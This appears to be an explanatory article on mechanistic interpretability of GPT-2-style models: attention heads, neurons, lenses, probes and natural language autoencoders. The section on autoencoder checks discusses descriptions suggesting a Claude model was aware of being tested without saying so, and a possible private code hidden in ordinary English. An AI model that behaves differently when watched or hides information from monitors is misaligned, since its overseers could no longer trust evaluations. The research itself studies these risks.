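# Mechanistic interpretability of GPT-2-style models and the effect of releasing their internals

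## The parts of GPT-2 that researchers examine

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. These are its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model computes, and its activations, the numbers the model computes for a given input. Someone who uses a language model through a website sees only the text it returns. OpenAI published the full weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and the model became a common subject of study in the field. The online *Model Selection Guide* ranks the GPT-2 family as the most studied in interpretability. The models are also practical to study because they run quickly even on an ordinary processor.

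GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. It scores every candidate for the next token, a small piece of text. To write a sentence, a program picks one candidate, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "GPT-style" covers all decoder-only transformers, which predict each token only from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "GPT-like" in the same sense. TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, loads more than 40 such models, and its tutorial uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four versions that OpenAI trained.

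### From text to vectors

Before GPT-2 small can process a prompt such as "The capital of France is", a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI built the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so that a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced GPT-2, gives a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The example prompt becomes five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space attached to the word after it.

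The model then uses two tables of weights to turn each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The first table holds an embedding of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The second holds 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in a prompt. For each token, the model looks up one row in each table and adds the two rows. OpenAI's code, which has a copy on the hosting site DagsHub, does this in one line and defines the whole model in fewer than 180 lines.

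The sum is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. The example has five residual streams of 768 numbers each. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers adds the output of its attention heads to every stream, then the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). A later addition can cancel an earlier one, but no layer replaces the stream. Each stream's final value is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

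### Attention heads

At the start, the vector at " is" holds information only about the word "is" and its place in the prompt. The MLPs process each position separately, so information about France has to arrive through an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices and obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much the position " is" should take from the position " France", it computes the dot product of the query at " is" with the key at " France" (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by 8, the square root of 64. A function called softmax turns the scores for all permitted positions into attention weights that are positive and sum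 to 1. Later positions get a weight of zero, so no token receives information from the text after it. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers:

output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of a_ij (x_j W_V) W_O

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, x_j is the vector at position j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Ferrando and colleagues use a rearrangement that separates the roles of a head's matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream once the attention weights are given.

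### MLP layers and neurons

The second addition in each layer comes from the MLP, whose formula is

MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out

In GPT-2 small, x is the normalised vector of 768 numbers at one position. The matrix W_in has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, four times the width of the residual stream, so x W_in is a list of 3,072 numbers. The bias vector b_in adds a constant to each of them. GELU then multiplies each resulting number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so large positive numbers barely change and large negative ones end up near zero. W_out maps the 3,072 results back to 768 numbers, and b_out adds a constant to each.

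A neuron is one of those 3,072 hidden units. Written out for neuron j, the formula comes apart into three pieces:

- an input weight vector, column j of W_in, with 768 numbers
- an activation, a_j = GELU(x · w_in,j + b_in,j), which is a single number
- an output weight vector, row j of W_out, again with 768 numbers

The MLP's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus b_out. If the dot product of x with a neuron's input vector, plus the bias, is 2, the activation is about 1.95, and the neuron adds 1.95 times its output vector to the residual stream. If the sum is −2, the activation is about −0.05 and the neuron adds almost nothing. Researchers say that a neuron "responds to" the inputs that activate it and "writes" what it adds to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used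 activations to find a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They used weights to find another that lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years.

A mathematical reason to begin with neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them is that GELU acts on each neuron separately. Without GELU, one could rotate the MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers into any other set of axes, undo the rotation in W_out, and get the same output, so there would be no reason to expect one set of axes to be more meaningful than another. GELU breaks this symmetry. According to Ferrando and colleagues, that makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own, though it does not guarantee that they are.

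### Layer normalisation, unembedding and logits

Before each attention block and each MLP, and once more after the last layer, GPT-2 normalises the vector:

LN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

The model subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by the matching learned number in γ, and adds the matching learned number in β. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 small does this at 25 places. This keeps the size of the vectors steady, which helps training.

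After the final normalisation, the unembedding turns the vector at each position into 50,257 logits, one score for each candidate next token. GPT-2 reuses the token embedding table for this step, so the logit for " Paris" after " is" equals the dot product of the final vector at " is" and the embedding of " Paris". Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

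Without the final normalisation, each head's and each neuron's share of a logit could be calculated exactly, because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. But the normalisation divides by σ, which depends on everything in the stream, so removing one head's contribution changes the scale of all the others. Researchers commonly treat σ as a constant and accept the error. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. They compared the constant-σ estimate with the true direct effect of deleting a head's output from the final sum, and found that the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect.

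The same team also removed the normalisation. They replaced σ with a fixed average at one place at a time and trained the model a little further after each removal, because removing everything at once damaged it irreparably. The discrepancy for GPT-2 small fell to zero, and its predictions became only slightly worse. On a filtered collection of texts, the loss (the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) rose by 0.09 for GPT-2 small and by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. On the unfiltered collection, the altered XL model did far worse on average, with a loss of 130 against 2.4, because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. Baroni and colleagues also caution that the altered models are internally similar but not identical to the originals, so an explanation of one needs checking on the other. A later version of the paper has the more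 modest title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which fits the evidence better because the largest model they altered has 1.5 billion parameters.

### How many parts there are

The four versions of GPT-2 share one design and differ in depth and width. Radford and colleagues list the number of layers and the vector width for each version, and *Model Selection Guide* lists the number of attention heads. The neuron counts are calculated by multiplication.

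| Version | Parameters | Layers | Vector width | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, for a total of 36,864. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 each, for a total of 307,200. The same calculation for GPT-2 medium gives 98,304, which matches the count that Gurnee and colleagues report.

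Parameters are a model's individual weights and biases. Older papers often give GPT-2 small's count as 117 million, but OpenAI later corrected it to 124 million in the notes to its code. About 57 million of these are in the MLPs, 28 million in the attention heads and 39 million in the two embedding tables. Without the embedding tables, the total is 85 million, which is probably why the TransformerLens tutorial describes the model as having 80 million.

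### Outputs, activations and weights

A researcher with a copy of GPT-2 can study three different things, and claims about one do not carry over automatically to another.

A model's outputs are its logits, or the text that a program picks using those logits. Outputs depend on the prompt, and they are all that a company needs to show its customers.

Activations also depend on the prompt, but they are intermediate results. Their number grows with the length of the text because every neuron takes a new value at each token. A 100-token prompt produces 3,686,400 neuron activations in GPT-2 small (100 tokens × 36,864 neurons) and 30,720,000 in GPT-2 XL. The small model's 144 heads add 727,200 attention weights for the same prompt (5,050 permitted pairs of positions per head). Despite their name, attention weights are activations, since the model computes them anew for each text.

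GPT-2's learned weights stay the same for every prompt. One neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,537 of them: 768 incoming, 768 outgoing and one bias. They determine what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active, but researchers cannot tell from the weights alone how often real text activates it, or on which words. Recorded activations show this, but only for the texts that someone ran through the model.

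### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers hope to find meaning in heads and neurons, and much of their vocabulary for describing it comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image recognition. *Zoom In* presents three claims about neural networks as speculative: features are the basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

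A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the feature is strongly present when the activations line up with that mixture. In the simplest case, the mixture is a single neuron. Olah and colleagues' strongest evidence for features came from curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Pictures that strongly activated these neurons showed curves at the expected angle, and artificial curves also activated them strongly. A detector with weights the team set by hand, based on their explanation of the neurons, behaved much like the original.

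Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example, which researchers re-examined in 2026, is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argued that it was not responding to a subtle likeness between cats and cars, because images optimised to activate it contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

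The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. Overlap between two features does little harm if they rarely occur together. The evidence in *Zoom In* was one striking case from InceptionV1, in which one layer had a clean car neuron and the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

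A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, the components were features and the connections were the weights between them. For example, early curve detectors excited later ones for similar angles and inhibited those for opposing angles. An explanation of a circuit can be tested by changing the circuit's weights, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the result.

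Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality, based on a few simple visual features that recurred across several networks. Gurnee and colleagues later tested a version of the claim on language models. They searched five replications of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights, for neurons in different copies that were active on the same text, using 100 million tokens. They scored each neuron by the strength of its best matches minus the strength of the best matches that randomly mixed neurons produced. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded their threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small, and they acknowledged that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

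Those figures are low for models with the same design and training data, where agreement should be easiest to find. They are evidence against universality at the level of single neurons. They leave open whether features are universal, because two models could share a direction that lines up with one neuron in the first model and is spread across hundreds in the second. Most of the few neurons that did recur had a clear interpretation.

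## Recording activations and reading them as predictions of the next token

When GPT-2 runs normally, the program discards each activation after using it and keeps only the logits. To study activations, a researcher has to save them during the run, usually with a hook, a small function that the program calls at a chosen point in the computation. The hook receives the activation at that point and can save a copy. If it returns nothing, the run continues as normal, but if it returns a new value, the model uses that value instead.

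### Hooks and caches

The TransformerLens tutorial shows how hooks save and change activations, using a toy network that squares its input and adds 3, then squares the result and subtracts 4. An input of 5 becomes 25, 28, 784 and finally 780, and hooks save each of these values. A hook that replaces the 784 with zero changes the output to −4. Researchers change GPT-2's activations in the same way to test their effects. Hooks stay attached until someone removes them, so a crashed run can leave behind a hook that silently alters later results.

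TransformerLens surrounds every activation in GPT-2 with a point where a hook can attach, and one command runs the model and saves them all in a cache. The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens, but by default the library puts a special marker token in front, which makes six positions. For each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the cache then holds the following:

| Saved activations | Size |
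|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer, between attention and MLP, and after the layer | 3 arrays of 6 × 768 |
| Normalised inputs to the attention heads and to the MLP | 2 arrays of 6 × 768 |
| The divisor σ for each normalisation | 2 arrays of 6 × 1 |
| Queries, keys, values and the heads' averaged values | 4 arrays of 6 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention scores and attention weights | 2 arrays of 12 × 6 × 6 |
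| Neurons before and after GELU | 2 arrays of 6 × 3,072 |
| Outputs of the attention heads together and of the MLP | 2 arrays of 6 × 768 |

With the embeddings and the final normalisation, that makes 208 arrays and about 1.07 million numbers for a five-word prompt. Some of the arrays are duplicates, since the stream leaving one layer is also the input to the next. For long texts, researchers usually attach a hook only to the activation they need.

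The marker token affects the measurements. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to copy usually puts its weight on the first token. Putting the marker there keeps this from interfering with the first real word. The tutorial includes a prompt in which Mary gives milk to someone and the correct next token is " Claire". GPT-2 small's logit for " Claire" is higher than its logit for " Mary" by 6.75 with the marker and by 2.78 without it.

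nnsight, a library from Northeastern University, works differently. It wraps a model's existing code, and the researcher writes ordinary Python statements that pick out the activations to save or change. TransformerLens instead copies the weights into its own version of the model, with the same names for every model family, so an analysis of GPT-2 can be rerun on another model by changing one word. By default, it also removes the mean from everything that the layers write to the residual stream and merges the learned numbers of each normalisation into the weights that follow. The output probabilities stay the same, but the saved vectors do not match those from the original code entry by entry.

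### The logit lens and the tuned lens

GPT-2 small turns a residual stream vector into logits only after layer 12. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied that last step to the earlier vectors too. The method is the logit lens:

logits_ℓ = LN_final(x_ℓ) W_U

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ, LN_final is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. For ℓ = 12, the formula gives GPT-2 small's actual output. For ℓ = 6, it gives the prediction the model would make if the last six layers added nothing.

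Applying the formula at every layer produces a sequence of predictions. In a made-up example at the token " is", the top candidate before the first layer might be " is", because GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding. It might be " the" after layer 5, " located" after layer 8, and " Paris" from layer 10 onwards, with its probability rising from 10% to 40%. A researcher would conclude that layers 9 and 10 were mainly responsible for making " Paris" the top candidate.

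The lens can work because every layer adds to the same vector. If a middle layer adds a vector in the direction of the " Paris" embedding, it directly raises the logit of " Paris". But training only requires the last vector to be readable in this way. A middle layer can also write information in directions that later layers read and convert, and the lens then gives nonsense even though the information is there.

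*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and for GPT-Neo, a replication of GPT-2 by the research group EleutherAI. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Even where the outputs look reasonable, a feature may have different directions in different layers, which the paper calls representational drift.

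The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer:

logits_ℓ = LN_final(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U

For GPT-2 small, A_ℓ is a 768 × 768 matrix and b_ℓ is a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers freeze the model's weights and train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The matrix can turn a direction from layer 6 into the matching direction at the final layer, and the vector can supply what the later layers add on average. With this correction, the predictions usually approach the final output smoothly and improve at each layer, and GPT-Neo's early layers become readable.

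A drawback of the tuned lens is that part of the result comes from the lens itself. Because A_ℓ is trained to match the model's final output, it could learn to do some of the later layers' work on information that the model uses in another way. In causal experiments, the tuned lens relied on features similar to the model's own. Both lenses are also limited to describing activations as token predictions. They can show that " Paris" is a likely next token, but they show a property such as sarcasm only through the tokens it makes more likely.

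### Direct logit attribution

A lens shows the running total after each layer, but not which head or MLP contributed to it. Direct logit attribution splits the total into the contributions of individual components. Researchers usually apply it to the difference between two logits, which cancels anything that raises both equally. In one standard prompt, John and Mary go to a store together, and the text ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next token is " John", and TransformerLens gives a logit difference between " John" and " Mary" of 4.28 for GPT-2 small.

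Let d be the unembedding vector of " John" minus that of " Mary", and let c_k be the vector that component k added to the final residual stream. Then

logit difference = (1/σ) × sum over k of [(c_k − mean of c_k) ⊙ γ] · d + β · d

with σ, γ and β from the final normalisation. Each term in the sum belongs to one component. In an invented model with four components, a σ of 2 and a β · d of zero, the calculation might look like this:

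| Component | Before dividing by σ | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | 8 | 4.0 |
| Head B | −3 | −1.5 |
| MLP | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8 | 4.0 |

Head A provides most of the push towards " John", while Head B pushes towards " Mary". The total logit difference of 4 makes " John" about 55 times as probable as " Mary".

These shares are only correct while σ stays at 2. Without Head B, the middle column adds up to 11, and dividing by 2 gives a logit difference of 5.5, a rise of 1.5 that matches the table. But deleting Head B also changes σ. If σ fell to 1.6, the logit difference would be 6.9, a rise of 2.9. Head A's share would also go from 4 to 5, although Head A had not changed. Researchers therefore keep the σ from the original run, which makes the table add up but leaves the error that Baroni and colleagues measured.

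No head or MLP produces the last term, β · d, so it is easy to overlook. In GPT-2 it mostly reflects how common a token is, with " the" near the top and " RandomRedditor" near the bottom. It adds 1.30 in favour of " John" over " Mary" in every prompt, about 30% of the 4.28 in the example. Researchers can reduce its influence by averaging over prompts with the names swapped.

Direct contributions also exclude a component's effects through later components. Suppose an early head copies information about France to the position of " is", and a later MLP uses it to raise the logit for " Paris". The increase is attributed to the MLP, and the head's direct contribution may be close to zero, although the answer depends on both. Finding the head's indirect contribution requires changing its output and rerunning the rest of the model.

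### Linear probes

Many questions about activations are not about the next token. A researcher may want to know whether the residual stream contains the sentiment of a review or the grammatical number of a subject. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

To build a sentiment probe, the researcher runs GPT-2 on labelled reviews and saves the vector x at one layer and position for each review. They fit the 768 numbers in w and the number b so that p is near 1 for positive reviews and near 0 for negative ones. GPT-2's weights do not change. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on reviews it was not trained on.

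A high score shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the activations, but not that GPT-2 uses the label. For example, the residual stream at " France" starts with the embedding of " France", and a probe may well be able to recover from that vector that the word begins with F. The model can name the capital without using that fact. If no later head or MLP reads the direction w, moving x along w will flip the probe's answer and leave GPT-2's output almost unchanged. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as the length of positive reviews.

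The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, raises the same concern in its course material and adds that every probe needs a set of labels chosen in advance. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model could store the information in a form that no linear rule can recover.

### Asking a model to describe an activation

Newer methods use a language model's ability to write. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) inserts a saved activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue. The second prompt might repeat several words ("cat → cat, hello → hello") and end in a placeholder, whose activation the researcher replaces with the saved one. If the model then writes "France", the activation carried enough information for the model to name the country. This needs no training, but *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of such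 methods that models do it unreliably and that the results depend on the prompt.

Training improves the results. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model under study that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends the method for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. But training requires activations for which researchers already know the right answers, and a question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one of these oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave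 an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name.

### Natural language autoencoders

The main subject of that paper is a method that needs neither labels nor questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place of a token embedding, inside a fixed prompt, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads this text and tries to produce the original activation. The training loss is

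L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. The team scales activations to length 1. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the error as 2(1 − cos), which makes clear that only the angle between the two vectors counts.

Exact copies of the target model produce nonsense at first, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on summaries. They cut off texts at random points, saved the last activation, and had the model Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries.

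In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes one or more descriptions of each activation, and a description earns more reward the more closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

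The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of text. The method also needs a target model that writes well, which is a problem for GPT-2. Meng and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3 to describe features, which are single directions found by sparse autoencoders. With equal amounts of training data and at similar depths, the descriptions agreed with reference descriptions for 15% of features in the model with 1 billion parameters, 35% at 4 billion and 49% at 27 billion. GPT-2 small is much smaller than any of these, so a copy of it trained to describe activations would probably do so poorly.

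#### How researchers check the descriptions

The loss does not require z to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, the text became garbled in some runs while the reconstruction improved. The two models could also develop a private code inside normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

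They also edited descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

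The most persuasive case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote anything in it. This led the team to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples. Because they could easily have found none, this is better evidence than a description that merely sounds plausible.

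#### Where the descriptions go wrong

Verbalisers often make false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce the rate. One verbaliser, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), less carefully describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

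*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training criterion. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation represents. Šekrst and Geld apply this objection to one of the main results for Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate also fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registers whether a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way.

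Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure the gap by using a reconstructor to score how well different descriptions matched an activation. The verbaliser's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than copies of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with chance. The test covered one trained NLA and treated the original descriptions as true, although their details are often wrong, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The contrast between the two results is still what Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts.

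Another worry is that the descriptions may be accurate but add nothing to the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to test earlier methods, a model could do as well from the input text alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used tests designed to avoid this. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, was asked to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently held information that the model did not use when asked directly. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so these tests would show little for a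 model of that strength.

Bazzani and Mossing also found direct evidence that descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. All their test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, the scores for book period and for revealing the method behind a maths answer had fallen, even though reconstruction was still improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

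The results so far for explaining behaviour are discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a small edit to a prompt did or did not change a model's behaviour. In one, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of such edits, either from the transcript alone or with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

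## Finding what a neuron responds to and what it writes

Lenses, probes and verbalisers all read vectors that many components helped to build. A single neuron is smaller, with one activation per token. Researchers treat it as a detector with an input side, the set of texts that activate it, and an output side, what it adds to the residual stream when active. A label based on only one side can be wrong about the other.

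### Collecting the texts that activate a neuron

To find what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of text and saves the neuron's activation at every token. They read the 20 or so tokens with the highest activations, along with the words around them. If these are all places in Canada, they label the neuron "Canadian places".

The top 20 activations are a very small and unusual sample. If a neuron has a positive activation on 5% of 100 million tokens, it is active 5 million times, and the top 20 are four in every million of those. A neuron that responds strongly to Canadian places and moderately to ice hockey and French surnames could produce the same list as one that responds only to Canadian places.

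The choice of text also affects the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but the concept changed when the sentences came from a different collection of text. The team traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They found the same illusion in directions that combine several neurons. They advised testing every label on several collections.

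Sampling across the whole range of activations gives a fairer picture. The researcher divides the range into bands, reads random examples from each, and counts the tokens in each band. Two useful measures are the proportion of active tokens that fit the label and the proportion of tokens fitting the label that activate the neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues combined both in one score. They gave every token a yes-or-no label y, such as "the previous token contains a comma", and calculated how much of the variance in the neuron's activation v the label explains:

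score = 1 − [(1 − β) var(v | y = 0) + β var(v | y = 1)] / var(v)

Here β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". In an invented example, 1% of tokens follow a comma. The neuron's activation averages 4 on those tokens, with a variance of 0.5, and 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.02. The score is 0.86. If the neuron responds just as strongly to another 1% of tokens unrelated to commas, the score for the comma label falls to 0.45, although the top 20 examples might still all be tokens that follow a comma.

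### Kinds of neuron

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) sorted the neurons of OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was active. This distinction is clear in OPT because its activation function, ReLU, turns every negative number into exactly zero. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, meaning that they never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others responded to a single token or to an n-gram, a short sequence of tokens. Some were positional, responding mainly to a token's position in the text.

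GPT-2 has no dead neurons in this strict sense, because GELU returns small negative numbers where ReLU returns zero. Even in OPT, a "dead" neuron is one that never activated on the texts tested, and other texts might activate it.

Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests on the neurons that recurred across their copies of GPT-2 medium. The labels came from properties of the tokens and from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. They grouped the neurons into families (layers count from 0):

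| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or word fragment | First two layers |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the prompt | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the model |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan or text that is not in English | Not reported |

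Single-token neurons were the most common. They include alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The team found recurring alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Some single-token neurons respond differently to a whole word than to the same letters inside a longer word. These neurons are surprising because the embedding already identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to extend the embedding, which has only 768 to 1,600 numbers per token, depending on the version.

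The semantic family is probably larger than the tests showed, because semantic features are harder to label. A program can easily check whether a token contains a digit, but someone has to mark the medical texts before there can be a label for "medical writing".

### Matching neurons across independently trained copies

To find these families, Gurnee and colleagues compared activations between copies. For each neuron in one copy, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the four other copies, then averaged the four values. They counted a neuron as universal if this average exceeded the one for random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5.

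About 1.3% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a small model from EleutherAI, but about 4% in GPT-2 small. The team suggests that larger models may have a smaller share, but Pythia-160M does not fit that pattern, since it is close in size to GPT-2 small.

A neuron that had a good match in one copy usually had one in all of them, usually at a similar depth. The universal neurons tended to have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, so they were inactive on most tokens and very active on a few. For the other neurons, the values before GELU followed a bell curve, with no gap between "on" and "off". A short label is unlikely to describe such a neuron well, no matter how a researcher samples its texts.

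Many universal neurons had activations nearly identical to those of other neurons in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker token at the start of a text. The team found very few duplicates when they compared weights instead. The neurons may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones, or each may make its own errors, so that their sum is more reliable than any one of them. This could explain why the model uses several neurons where one with larger output weights would seem to be enough. Either way, removing one may change little, which complicates the ablation experiments that researchers use to test causes.

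### Reading the output weights as tokens

On the output side, a researcher can start without any text. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding gives 50,257 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary:

z = w_out W_U

When the neuron's activation is positive, it raises the logits of tokens with positive numbers and lowers those of tokens with negative numbers. Multiplying z by the activation and dividing by σ from the final normalisation gives the direct change in each logit.

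Sorting the tokens by z and reading both ends of the list shows what a neuron promotes and suppresses. To find neurons with a clear effect automatically, Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a list:

kurtosis(z) = average of (z − μ)⁴ / s⁴

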